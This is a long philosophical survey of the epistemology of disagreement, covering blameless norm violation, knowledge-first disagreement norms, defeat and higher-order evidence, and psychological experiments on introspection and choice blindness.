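Suppose that Fred ought to give money to whichever of two charities is more effective, and knows this. He does thorough research, and all his evidence suggests that Charity B is more effective, so he gives to B. But Charity A is in fact more effective. Fred has violated a norm that he knew, so on the Alignment View he is to blame, and that verdict seems wrong.

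Srinivasan compares Fred with George, who gives his sick dog a medicine that he has good reason to think will save her. The medicine is toxic and kills her. Philosophers writing about moral luck usually say that someone like George controls his action but not its outcome. This doesn't explain Fred's case, because his donation is itself the violation, whatever happens to the money. Srinivasan argues that neither man controlled whether his action violated a norm, which she calls bad performance luck. Fred chose to give to Charity B, but he didn't choose to give to the less effective charity.

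Anyone who tries to follow a norm that isn't transparent can have this kind of bad luck, since they may do their best and still be unable to know which action complies. If blame depends on the quality of a person's will, as Srinivasan thinks plausible, they aren't to blame. And if no norm is transparent, competent people can blamelessly violate any norm they know, including norms about their own minds. Suppose the diner's confidence in $43 was just short of highly justified, so that Lackey's norm requires him to give way. If he thinks hard about how justified it was, wrongly concludes that it was justified enough, and stands firm, he is in the same position as Fred.

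Ignorance doesn't always excuse. Someone who promised to collect a friend from the airport and forgot may be unable to know that they ought to be on their way, but they still seem to be to blame. Srinivasan replies that this depends on why they forgot: they are to blame if they were careless, but not if they forgot because of a knock on the head. Her argument relies only on cases without carelessness, and Fred's case is one of them because he researched thoroughly.

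People can also comply with a norm by luck. If Fred had given to Charity A out of meanness, believing it was less effective, he would have done what he ought without deserving any credit. The same could happen with a transparent norm, because he could know that he ought to give to A and do so only for the pleasure of depriving B.

### Wrongs without blame

An internalist could say Fred did nothing wrong, because he ought to give to the charity his evidence favours. But someone can also misjudge what their evidence favours, however careful they are.

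Littlejohn (2016), in *Objectivism and Subjectivism in Epistemology*, offers another reason to think that people can do wrong without being at fault. Suppose you punish Agnes for a crime because of misleading evidence, and later discover that she was innocent. You then have a special obligation to make it up to her, which an uninvolved person who could help her just as well doesn't have. Littlejohn infers that you wronged her, though you couldn't have known it. On his view, duties of repair don't depend on the agent's perspective in the way that blame and credit do. Subjectivists can resist this argument, but they have to give up plausible claims to do so. Michael Zimmerman, who thinks that what we ought to do depends on expected value, denies both that punishing the innocent is always wrong and that we have a duty to repair wrongs of this kind.

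The example doesn't carry over neatly to disagreement. If Anna dismisses Carl, tells a newspaper that the grey horse won, and later learns that it didn't, she ought to correct the report. But she ought to do this even if she was right to dismiss him on the evidence she had, so her duty doesn't show that she violated a norm of belief.

Philosophers who accept blameless wrongdoing can still connect obligation with blame. Mason (2023) defends the view that an action is wrong if and only if it violates standards that a person would be blameworthy for violating without an excuse. On this view, Fred acted wrongly but has an excuse. The view preserves part of Ross's idea, since anyone who fails in an obligation either is to blame or has an excuse.

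Defenders of the knowledge norm of belief rely heavily on excuses. They say that a careful person with misleading evidence has an excuse for their false belief but no justification. *Epistemic normativity and the justification-excuse distinction* discusses Mikkel Gerken's charge that this move is ad hoc. Another difficulty is that people in very different conditions may have an excuse. Hughes mentions people with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced someone they love. They are not to blame, but they are profoundly irrational. The careful person seems to have done much better, and saying that both have an excuse doesn't capture the difference. Williamson tries to capture it by asking whether the person believes what someone disposed to comply with the norm would believe.

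A harder problem arises when people knowingly violate a norm. Suppose one of two charities, A and B, is excellent and the other is a fraud, and Fred can't find out which. He gives to a third charity, C, which he knows to be good but not the best. Nobody would blame him, though they might blame him for gambling on A. He can't plead that he was trying to give to the most effective charity, because he wasn't. Donald Regan, Jackson and Derek Parfit have discussed cases of this kind, and some subjectivists conclude that people like Fred are blameless because they did what they ought. Srinivasan is unsure what to say about these cases but thinks they raise a separate question from hers.

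The KDN may face a similar case. Suppose Anna knows that either she or Carl saw the finish well enough to know who won, but she can't tell which of them did. Suppose also that this person's knowledge survives the disagreement, and that if it is Carl who knows, Anna could come to know by trusting him. The KDN then requires her to stand firm if she is the one who knows and to trust Carl if he is. She can work out that suspending judgment violates the norm, yet it seems the only sensible response. A defender could reply that Anna can't have knowledge while she is so unsure who saw the finish, so the norm requires her to suspend judgment after all. This reply depends on whether such doubts destroy knowledge.

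### Norms that people can usually follow

Internalists can drop the demand that people always know what a norm requires, and say instead that a norm is better, other things being equal, if people know more often what it requires. If people could apply one disagreement norm in nine disputes out of ten and another in only four, that would be a reason to prefer the first, just as simplicity is a reason to prefer a theory. Internalists can also prefer norms that people rarely violate blamelessly.

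Srinivasan accepts that guidance comes in degrees, but points out that internalists who give this reply lose a favourite argument. They often reject an external norm simply because people can't always follow it, or can violate it blamelessly. If this is true of every norm, internalists need evidence that it happens more often with external ones.

Hughes thinks that rationality may be no easier to recognise than truth. People tend to accept evidence for what they already believe, and they usually can't detect this bias by introspection. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke say that bad judgments, unlike bad food, don't smell. Hughes adds that people have billions of beliefs, so they will constantly fail to know what either norm requires. But the proportion matters too, because a norm that people can't apply to a tenth of their beliefs is a better guide than one they can't apply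 to half, even if both leave them with millions of beliefs they can't assess. Hughes also argues that the comparison has to include every possible thinker, because the most basic norms of belief apply to all of them. An internalist who wants advice for actual people can reasonably reject this.

In *Internalism without Luminosity*, Schoenfield (2015) agrees that access won't single out internal conditions, since people can usually know about ordinary objects in front of them in good light. She defends a moderate internalism on other grounds. In her main example, Paul Revere plans to light one lantern if the British come by land and two if they come by sea. His friends worry about decoys. John Hancock tells them not to, because the plan depends on how the British are coming, not on how they appear to be coming. The others see that he is mistaken, because if Revere adopts this plan, he will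 light the lanterns according to how things appear to him. The plan is therefore a good one only if appearances are likely to be accurate.

Revere doesn't need to know how things appear to him, or even to think about it. Appearances matter because they are the more immediate cause of what he does. Schoenfield concludes that we should judge any plan for forming beliefs by the internal plan people will in fact carry out if they adopt it. If Anna adopts the KDN, she will trust Carl when he seems to her to know, and if Harry adopts it, he will dismiss everyone who thinks that 2 + 2 = 4.

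Schoenfield suggests that something similar may hold for blame. Suppose, as Sinan Dogramaci has proposed, that we blame people for their beliefs to change how they form beliefs. Someone who adopts the KDN and tries as hard as possible to follow it will trust whoever seems to know. If we want them to go on following it, we have no reason to blame them when appearances mislead them. So blame should depend on internal conditions even if the norm is external. This doesn't restore the Alignment View, since a person misled in this way violates the norm without being to blame.

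In *Rescuing a Traditional Argument for Internalism*, McAllister tries to restore a guarantee of compliance. An experienced driver sees brake lights and brakes without consulting a rule or thinking about what they see. In the same way, he argues, a mental state can prompt a belief directly, whether or not the person knows they are in that state. Someone with the right dispositions would therefore always comply with norms about such states, even if a demon were deceiving them. No dispositions could guarantee compliance with a norm about reliability, because the same experiences can have reliable causes in one world and unreliable ones in another.

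The guarantee requires very precise dispositions. If Anna may keep her belief only while her memory of the finish is vivid enough, she must be disposed to give it up exactly when the memory stops being vivid enough. McAllister could choose norms that fit people's dispositions more closely, but then what people ought to believe would depend partly on where they happen to stop believing.

McAllister also relies on an unusual account of blame, on which blaming someone for a belief means recognising a defect in their intellectual character and responding negatively to it. On this account, any unjustified belief formed without interference reveals such a defect, so the person is blameworthy for it. But people may be unable to detect their own biases, let alone remove them. Ross and Steup wanted to ensure that nobody is to blame for what they couldn't help, and McAllister's account doesn't do this.

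McAllister grants, for the sake of argument, that people can't always know their own mental states, and agrees that the fact that they often can doesn't by itself favour internalism. Schoenfield accepts that there is nothing wrong with adopting an external plan when appearances are likely to be accurate. Srinivasan allows that a norm people can follow more often may be better for that reason. A supporter of the Equal Weight View can therefore still complain that people often can't tell who has knowledge, but must show that people can more often tell who their peers are.

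## Later knowledge-first norms and the dispute over defeat

Broncano-Berrocal and Simion object that the KDN is uninformative and that it ranks the possible outcomes wrongly. They do not object to its lack of transparency, because they agree with Hawthorne and Srinivasan that no plausible norm is transparent. They too want a norm for all disagreements, not only those between peers.

### Goals and instructions

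Norms that serve a goal usually contain information about how to reach it. Speed limits help make traffic safe, and the advice to study biology helps people become biologists. "Drive safely!" and "Become a biologist!" would be much less useful, because they only repeat the goal. If knowledge is the goal of inquiry, as Hawthorne and Srinivasan hold, a norm of believing only what one knows has the same fault.

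This objection differs from the complaint that people can't always tell whether they are following the Knowledge Disagreement Norm (KDN). A driver with a broken speedometer may not be able to tell whether they are obeying a speed limit, but they can still learn something from it that they can't learn from "Drive safely!" A defender who treats the KDN as a standard and leaves advice to a separate procedure, such as using a calculator, can accept most of the objection. They would still have to explain why the norm follows from the goal, a step Hawthorne and Srinivasan treat as natural.

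The complaint about ranking is harder to answer. Hawthorne and Srinivasan place suspending judgment above every belief that falls short of knowledge. Suppose Anna correctly believes that the grey horse won, and has fairly good reasons, but stood too far away to know. The KDN requires her to give up her belief, although she seems closer to knowledge with it than without it. It also requires Carl to suspend judgment when he could have replaced a false belief with a true one. Philosophers since Plato have struggled to explain why knowledge is better than true belief, and the KDN needs the stronger claim that even having no opinion is better than a true belief that isn't knowledge. Broncano-Berrocal and Simion instead rank true belief second only to knowledge.

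A defender might appeal to fallback obligations. People ought not to hurt their friends, but if they do, they ought to apologise. Similarly, perhaps Anna ought to have knowledge but, failing that, ought at least to believe the truth. Broncano-Berrocal and Simion reply that the KDN already specifies a fallback, which is to suspend judgment. Believing the truth could only be a further fallback for people who fail to suspend, so it would rank below suspension.

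### The norm of epistemic improvement

Their alternative ranks the properties that a belief or credence can have, such as being knowledge, being true or being justified, by how close each comes to the goal of inquiry, whatever that goal is. When two people disagree, each ought to move towards the other's view if and only if the resulting attitude would rank higher than their present one. Otherwise they ought to hold steadfast.

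A person's present attitude is the one they have after learning of the disagreement, because the news may already have weakened their confidence or justification. The norm compares it with the attitude they would have after changing their mind, not with the other person's attitude. Suppose a three-year-old has a better justified belief about the formula of sulphonic acid than an adult. If only justification matters, the adult should still hold steadfast, because a small child's word on chemistry would give her very little justification. She should trust the child if truth matters most and the child is right.

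Broncano-Berrocal and Simion illustrate how their norm differs from the KDN with a climate-change denier talking to a friend who knows that the climate is changing. The denier can't bring herself to believe it outright, but what her friend tells her could make her more confident of it. She can't gain knowledge this way, so the KDN requires her to suspend judgment. To apply their own norm, they use a simple ranking with knowledge at the top, followed by true belief, credence supported by evidence, suspension and false belief. On this ranking she ought to adopt the higher credence, which seems right, because people who argue with deniers hope to move them as far towards the truth as possible.

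The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the KDN applies only to outright belief, and someone who suspends judgment about a claim can still think it 70 per cent probable.

The norms differ more sharply over true answers that someone has merely guessed. Suppose the model only guessed that 17 × 24 is 408, and the user insists on 418, which is also a guess. If we treat the answers as beliefs, the KDN requires both to suspend judgment. On the simple ranking, the model ought to keep 408 and the user ought to adopt it, because a true belief is better than none. If the model had guessed 418 and the user 408, the model ought to have switched to 408. This is strange, because neither party has grounds that favour 408.

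Broncano-Berrocal and Simion could avoid it by ranking unjustified true beliefs below suspension, because their norm is compatible with any ranking. But the norm then gives no verdict until someone supplies a ranking, and they note that with the ranking implicit in the KDN, it gives the same verdicts as the KDN.

The improvement norm also requires as much access to the facts as the KDN does. If a ranking puts truth above falsehood, people often have to know who is right before they can tell whether a change would be an improvement. Broncano-Berrocal and Simion concede that their norm isn't transparent but say that, unlike the KDN, it is fully informative, because it recommends a way to get closer to the goal. But "get closer to knowledge" hardly seems more informative than "get knowledge", just as "drive more safely" adds little to "drive safely". A ranking based only on justification would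 require less access to the facts, but people would then have to estimate how well justified they are, as they do under Lackey's norm.

### Faria's two norms

Faria keeps knowledge as the goal but separates what is good from what people ought to do. For example, a good school is safe, so a school board ought to hire safety monitors. But the board may hire monitors who turn out to be incompetent, or it may hire none and still have a safe school because the teachers work overtime.

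Faria proposes one norm of each kind for disagreement. Holding firm is a good attitude if and only if one knows the disputed claim. But one must hold firm if and only if one's belief comes from good cognitive dispositions, meaning ones that tend to produce knowledge in normal cases. Ordinary eyesight involves such dispositions, but wishful thinking doesn't. Someone whose dispositions are bad should move towards the other party's view if that party's dispositions are better. If both parties' are equally bad, he thinks it most reasonable to suspend judgment.

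In the restaurant case, the diner must not simply stand firm, because ignoring a peer about a sum that is easy to get wrong doesn't normally lead to knowledge. If he knows that the share is $43, standing firm would still be good in Faria's first sense. When Harry denies that 2 + 2 = 4, Lackey must stand firm, because dismissing a peer about such a simple sum normally leads to knowledge.

Faria also imagines two brains in vats whose experiences are all illusions. One forms beliefs carefully and the other carelessly, and they disagree. Neither has knowledge, so a knowledge norm would require both to give up their beliefs. Faria thinks the careful one deserves praise, not merely an excuse, for keeping its belief, because the same dispositions would produce knowledge in normal conditions.

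To apply the second norm, people have to know whether their dispositions normally produce knowledge. Faria argues that the norm gives them more guidance than a bare knowledge norm, since they can usually try to be open-minded, follow the evidence and consider objections. He admits that this isn't always possible. A farmer in an isolated community may decide when to sow by the local method of burying a goat and waiting for rain, and have no way to develop better habits. Faria says such a person has an excuse, or that the norm applies only where people can develop good dispositions.

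But advice such as "be open-minded" is a separate rule that may help people comply with the norm. Whether a disposition normally leads to knowledge is as external as whether a process is reliable. People also need to know which disposition they are exercising. Both the diner who ignores his friend and Lackey when she ignores Harry are dismissing a peer. Faria distinguishes the two cases by how easily each person could have made a mistake, and someone who can't judge this can't tell which case is like their own.

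### Believing what one probably knows

A person who doesn't know whether they know something can still ask how likely it is that they do. In *Defeaters as Indicators of Ignorance*, Dutant and Littlejohn argue that it is rational to believe something if and only if it is probable enough, on one's evidence, that one is in a position to know it. They accept that people ought to believe what they can know and nothing else. Their proposal is a way to manage the risk of violating this norm when one is uncertain what it requires.

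A high probability of being right isn't enough to make outright belief rational. Someone with one of a million lottery tickets is almost certain to lose, but they can't know before the draw that they will. The probability that they know is zero, so it isn't rational for them to believe outright that they will lose. It can be rational to believe a football result in the newspaper, even if misprints are more common than winning tickets, because readers usually come to know results that way.

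In the restaurant case, the diners' answers conflict, so at most one of them knows the right share. If nothing in the first diner's evidence favours him over his friend, the probability that he knows is at most one half. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that neither knows, it is 45 per cent. Dutant and Littlejohn find it natural to require a probability of more than one half, so on their proposal he ought to suspend judgment. Lackey, however, can go on believing that 2 + 2 = 4, because Harry's denial barely affects the probability that she knows it.

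The proposal also helps when Anna knows that either she or Carl saw the finish well enough, but not which one. Unlike the KDN, it allows her to suspend judgment, because neither standing firm nor trusting Carl is likely enough to give her knowledge.

It also rules out some stubborn replies, such as "Nobody could know the answer, but I'm right." Believing a claim is rational only if the probability that one can know it is above one half. Believing that one can't know the claim is likewise rational only if the probability that one can know *that* is above one half. Since people can only know what is true, the probability that one can't know the claim must then be above one half too. The probabilities that one can and can't know the claim would add up to more than one, so nobody can rationally believe both things.

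To apply Dutant and Littlejohn's norm, people must know what their own evidence makes probable, though they needn't know who is right. By Williamson's argument, they can't always know what their evidence makes probable, especially near the threshold. A belief can also be irrational under the norm even when it is knowledge. The person looking at Williamson's unmarked clock knows the range in which the hand lies, but the probability that they know it is only 1/11.

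Faria prefers his own norm because he thinks it isn't probable that victims of massive deception know anything about their surroundings, even if they have good dispositions. Whether it is probable depends on what counts as evidence. A victim's evidence may be as good as anyone's if evidence consists of how things look, but the victim has much less if it consists of what people know. Dutant and Littlejohn take no official position on what counts as evidence.

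### Knowledge that survives the evidence against it

The KDN's demands depend heavily on whether disagreement can destroy knowledge. Epistemologists use "defeat" to mean the loss of knowledge or justification through new evidence. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, Aisha is flying a small, unpressurised plane and wondering whether she has enough fuel. Evidence that thin air may be impairing her reasoning seems to undermine her confidence in her calculations, even if they are correct. A peer's disagreement would seem to work the same way, as evidence that one's own reasoning has gone wrong.

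Lasonen-Aarnio (2010), in *Unreasonable knowledge*, observes that both internalists and externalists usually accept that misleading evidence can destroy knowledge. She argues that externalists should take the opposite view seriously. In one of her examples, which Faria retells, Suzy sees a red wall and believes that it is red. A trustworthy authority then tells her, wrongly, that a red light is shining on it, but Suzy ignores the warning and goes on trusting her eyes. Neither the wall nor her eyesight has changed, so if her belief was safe before, it seems to be safe now. If so, she still knows that the wall is red.

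Ignoring such warnings is still a bad disposition, because trustworthy people are usually right about the lighting. Lasonen-Aarnio therefore calls knowledge like Suzy's unreasonable. Reasonable people follow policies that generally produce knowledge, but a bad policy can also produce it on a particular occasion. In a passage that Carter quotes in *Collateral Conflicts and Epistemic Norms*, Lasonen-Aarnio writes that "sometimes being stubborn pays off". Similarly, if the model multiplied 17 by 24 reliably and kept its answer, the user's disagreement would not make the answer less safe. But a model that ignored every correction would often keep wrong answers.

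A critic can question whether Suzy's method is still the same. She used to trust her eyes, and now she trusts them despite what reliable people tell her. In many cases where people do that, the warning is correct and the belief is false. Whether this makes her belief unsafe depends on whether those cases are similar enough to her own, and Williamson's account of safety provides no independent way to decide whether they are.

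Carter discusses an example of Williamson's that is closer to ordinary disagreement. A competent mathematician has proved a surprising theorem. Several distinguished colleagues tell her the proof contains a subtle fallacy, and she can't quite follow their explanations. The proof is valid. She ignores the criticism and goes on believing the proof works, because she clearly understands it.

Supporters of defeat say the mathematician no longer knows that her proof is valid. Williamson and Lasonen-Aarnio say she still knows but shows a bad disposition by ignoring well-qualified critics. Ernest Sosa thinks she knows and has done nothing wrong. He argues that in mathematics and philosophy people want to understand the answer for themselves, much as people who enjoy crosswords don't want to copy out the published solution. Carter defends Sosa's view by distinguishing reconsidering a belief from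 revising it. The mathematician may have good reason to check her proof again, but she shouldn't give up her belief merely because other people reject it.

Sosa's view helps little in most disputes. The diners want to pay the right amount and don't care who works it out, and the pharmacy customer only wants to avoid a dangerous combination of medicines. Even in mathematics, wanting to work something out yourself doesn't make your answer more likely to be right. Carter accepts this, but denies that the mathematician has to think she is more reliable than her critics.

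Dutant and Littlejohn's account allows a compromise. A valid proof is as strong a ground as anyone could have, so it is hard to see how the colleagues' testimony could make the theorem less probable. But the testimony does make it less probable that the mathematician knows the theorem, and on this account that can make her belief irrational, even though she might still know the theorem, just as the person looking at the clock knows the range.

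### Where Hawthorne and Srinivasan stand

Commentators differ on whether Hawthorne and Srinivasan think disagreement can destroy knowledge. Broncano-Berrocal and Simion count them among the knowledge-first epistemologists who reject defeat. Carter says only that their chapter "arguably" implies that someone like the mathematician keeps her knowledge. Faria cites the chapter for the weaker claim that evidence about one's own reliability is not always a sign of ignorance. *Reply to Machery* (Walters 2021) quotes a passage in which Nick Hughes treats the KDN and the rejection of defeat as separate theses that can be combined, and cites Lasonen-Aarnio for the second.

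Hughes's reading best fits the wording of the KDN, which leaves open whether Carl's disagreement has already destroyed any knowledge Anna had. Hawthorne and Srinivasan doubt whether people who know something should give it up when others disagree. This suggests some sympathy with the view that knowledge survives disagreement, but they could have these doubts without holding that it always survives.

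If learning of a disagreement usually destroys knowledge, the KDN will require people to suspend judgment in the vast majority of disagreements. Broncano-Berrocal and Simion think this would be extreme. They assume for the sake of argument that Hawthorne and Srinivasan can avoid this result by rejecting defeat, though they are sceptical of that move.

### Machery and Hughes on dogmatism

An argument about philosophical method depends on the same question. Philosophers often test a theory by describing a case, such as the restaurant bill, and asking what the right verdict is. Edouard Machery argues in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) that they should mostly stop doing this. When experimental philosophers present such cases to different groups of people, the answers often vary. Machery says these people disagree as peers, unless they are merely using words differently. He holds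 that peers who are likely to disagree about a case ought to suspend judgment about it. He concludes that philosophers should suspend judgment about nearly all such cases, except those known not to divide peers, and that it would be dogmatic to refuse.

Hughes objected in 2019 that this argument is self-defeating, because it relies on the view that peers should suspend judgment, which philosophers reached by thinking about the kind of cases that Machery wants them to distrust. Hughes also pointed to an alternative that combines the KDN with the claim that knowledge can survive disagreement. A philosopher who knows the right verdict on a case could then keep it, even if their peers reject it.

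Machery replied that he doesn't need to rely on cases. He argued that each of the leading theories of disagreement, such as Adam Elga's version of the Equal Weight View and Kelly's Total Evidence View, supports suspending judgment here, so the conclusion follows whichever of them is right. He said he left out Hawthorne and Srinivasan's chapter because it was less influential. By June 2019 it had 43 citations, while Elga's paper had 659 and Kelly's had 431.

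Walters replies that citation counts measure how often people discuss a paper, not whether its argument is sound. Once we add the KDN, combined with the rejection of defeat, to the list of plausible theories, the theories on the list no longer all support the same conclusion. Machery could argue instead that if it is 80 per cent probable that one of the leading theories is right, it is at least 80 per cent probable that peers should suspend judgment. But he would then need a reason to think the leading theories are that likely to be right. Walters also credits a referee with the point that Machery would probably have to use cases to argue against the KDN, which would be inconsistent with his own argument.

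The KDN conflicts with Machery's call to suspend judgment only if knowledge survives disagreement. If peer disagreement over a case destroys everyone's knowledge of the right verdict, and trusting the other side wouldn't restore it, the KDN also requires everyone to suspend judgment. Even if knowledge does survive, the norm offers philosophers little reassurance, because it permits only those who know the right verdict to keep it, and those who are wrong may feel just as sure.

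### The conciliationist's answer

Conciliationists have to explain what the diner who correctly worked out $43 loses when his friend says $45. One suggestion is that the evidence for the two answers is now equally strong. Littlejohn rejects this in *Disagreement and Defeat*. If your evidence favoured the other person's view before you knew you disagreed, learning of the disagreement is unlikely to strengthen the case for yours.

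A more promising answer is that the friend's sum is evidence about the diner's reliability. He should treat his own reasoning as he would a thermometer that gives a different reading from another, equally good one. His original reasons may be as strong as before, but he has less reason to trust his assessment of them. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, the conciliationist Jonathan Matheson concludes that widespread disagreement leaves people much less justified in their controversial beliefs about religion, philosophy, politics and science.

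This answer is hard to express in probabilities. In standard probability theory every arithmetical truth has a probability of 1, so nothing the friend says could lower the probability that the diner's correct sum is right. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* considers treating our reasoning like any other instrument, and argues that this approach can't coherently support defeat when people are rationally uncertain about what rationality requires.

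Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that anyone who accepts defeat by this kind of evidence needs a two-level theory of justification. Roughly, people should believe what their evidence supports, but also give up a belief when they have evidence that they reasoned badly. These demands seem to conflict when someone reasoned well but has misleading evidence that they didn't. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*, replies that one can accept defeat without such dilemmas. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, says that some theories of defeat escape her main argument and that another of her arguments relies on an unjustifiable assumption.

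Taking knowledge as basic doesn't force anyone to reject defeat either. Simion defends a knowledge-first account in *Defeat* on which defeaters are indicators of ignorance. A conciliationist could also concede that knowledge survives disagreement and say that they were asking about the reasonable response to it. Lasonen-Aarnio agrees that people who stubbornly ignore good evidence against their beliefs are unreasonable, and Faria's second norm forbids the diner to stand firm. The conciliationist would then disagree with a supporter of the KDN about which kind of assessment "ought" should express.

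Conciliationism has a self-defeat problem of its own, because philosophers who seem to be peers disagree about it. A conciliationist who meets a steadfast opponent should apparently become less confident in the view. Matheson (2015), in *Epistemic Norms and Self-Defeat*, defends his view that we should solve the problem by revising how we understand conciliatory views. Hawthorne and Srinivasan's conclusion suggests another reply. If people can be subject to a norm without being able to know what it requires, they might also be subject to one they can't reasonably believe. Conciliationism could then be true even if its supporters ought to suspend judgment about it.

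## Experiments on how well people know their own minds

On the invented figures used earlier, the woman can tell how she feels for 98 per cent of the cold morning. Williamson's argument allows that people may generally know their own minds that well, since it establishes failures only close to boundaries. Psychologists have looked for failures away from these boundaries and have reported some large ones.

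How large they are depends on what people are trying to know. The first diner believes that each share is $43, with a confidence of, say, 0.9. He based this belief on a sum he did in his head from a total he read on the bill. He could know one of these facts without knowing the others.

To apply any disagreement norm, a person has to know what he believes, or he can't tell whether he and his friend disagree. The Equal Weight View also requires him to know how confident he is. Lackey's norm, Kelly's early view and the KDN require him to know what his belief rests on, because this largely determines whether the belief is well justified, is supported by the evidence or amounts to knowledge.

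### Stockings, cords and a detergent

The best-known evidence that people misjudge what influences their choices comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977). *Telling More Than We Can Know* describes asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested that it had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

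In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the average rate of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

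Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier asked people to tie together two cords hanging from the ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution is to tie a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had established was no help. All of these people said the twirling had helped and the moving cord had not.

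Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices by looking for a plausible cause, such as a stocking's knit rather than its place on a table. The shoppers' failures of self-knowledge are very different from Williamson's borderline cases, because the position of the stockings had a large effect on their choices and they had no idea of it.

The experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A student may have been right that his mother's detergent was the main reason he thought of Tide, even if the word pair contributed.

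*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics about introspection confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might know that she compared the knit of four pairs of stockings and chose the last, without knowing why the last pair seemed best. This defends introspection but hardly helps someone apply Lackey's norm. If that pair seemed best because of its position, her belief about its quality was poorly justified, however well she remembers comparing the stockings.

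### Participants and observers

People can also give the right explanation without introspecting. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that someone counts as aware of an influence only if they report it more accurately than an observer who has just a general description of the situation. This is close to a test for privileged access, and researchers have since used similar comparisons on language models.

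In such a test, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women the file of a job applicant and varied five facts about her, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and then estimated how each fact had affected their ratings. For ratings of intelligence, the correlation between the estimated and actual effects was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. But observers who had never seen the file scored 0.98. For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the women's correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14, and the observers did about as badly. The women seem to have relied on the same general ideas about people as the observers.

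Critics reanalysed these data and found evidence that the women did have some access to their own reasoning. A larger and more recent set of experiments also suggests that people have some such access. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute and which method they had used, such as basing the choice on a single attribute. The researchers then worked out which weights and method best fitted the choices.

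The reported and fitted weights had an average correlation of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two experiments with homes, and 0.57 in the one with films. Between 35 and 47 per cent of participants identified their method correctly, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. About half the participants who chose homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

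Other people saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for describing the weights accurately. Their correlations were 0.17 lower than the participants' own for homes and 0.25 lower for films. So the participants knew something that their choices alone didn't reveal to an observer. Morris and colleagues think this was probably introspection, but acknowledge that participants might have drawn on private memories of earlier choices instead.

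These results are compatible with the stocking experiment. Morris and colleagues told people to pay attention to how they chose and tested considerations that were listed in front of them, whereas Nisbett and Wilson tested influences that hardly anyone would regard as a reason. Someone may know how much they cared about the kitchen and still not know that they tend to favour whatever is on the right.

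The diner's sum is fairly easy for him to report. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report accurately when they are following explicit rules, and he can say that he added 20 per cent and divided by five. It is harder for people to explain how they remember something. Most people can give their mother's maiden name at once but can say only that it came to them. The diner can probably tell whether he worked out the answer or it came to him in the same way. But a correct account of his steps won't reveal that he misread a smudged 3 as an 8.

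### Defending choices they had not made

People can seem not to know what they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and at most 26 per cent including those they reported afterwards.

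Most participants then gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Psychologists call sincere but false explanations like these confabulation. Independent raters found them as detailed, emotional and confident as the explanations participants gave for their real choices. A few participants described the face they had originally picked, so they had retained some memory of their real choice.

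The same trick works on opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed two of people's answers to a survey on moral questions. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers to a Swedish election survey, and people detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes.

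These people may have had no settled opinion, or may have changed their minds when they saw what looked like their own answer, so we can't conclude that they didn't know what they believed. If they changed their minds, they were wrong about what they had thought a few minutes earlier but might have been right about what they now thought.

Many participants may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (*Restoring sight in choice blindness*, 2025) tested this with a computer version of the experiment, in which 41 people chose between colour photographs. Participants pointed out 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick and asked which pictures had been swapped, the total rose to 92 per cent. Ten participants had never mentioned a swap, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.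 Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened at swaps they didn't mention.

The evidence was weaker for faces. In a second experiment with 23 people, participants pointed out 60 per cent of the swaps at the time and 72 per cent in total. They correctly identified only 29 per cent of those they had not pointed out at the time, compared with 83 per cent for the colour photographs. Their pupils widened even at swaps they never reported, but pupils can react to something the person is not aware of.

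Grassi and colleagues' test was easier than the original because it used no sleight of hand and gave people eight swaps to notice and five seconds to look at each picture. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews had confirmed his participants were not just afraid to say something odd was going on. Still, whether people mention a swap is clearly a poor measure of whether they noticed it. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents pointed out about 10 per cent of changes at the time and more than half afterwards.

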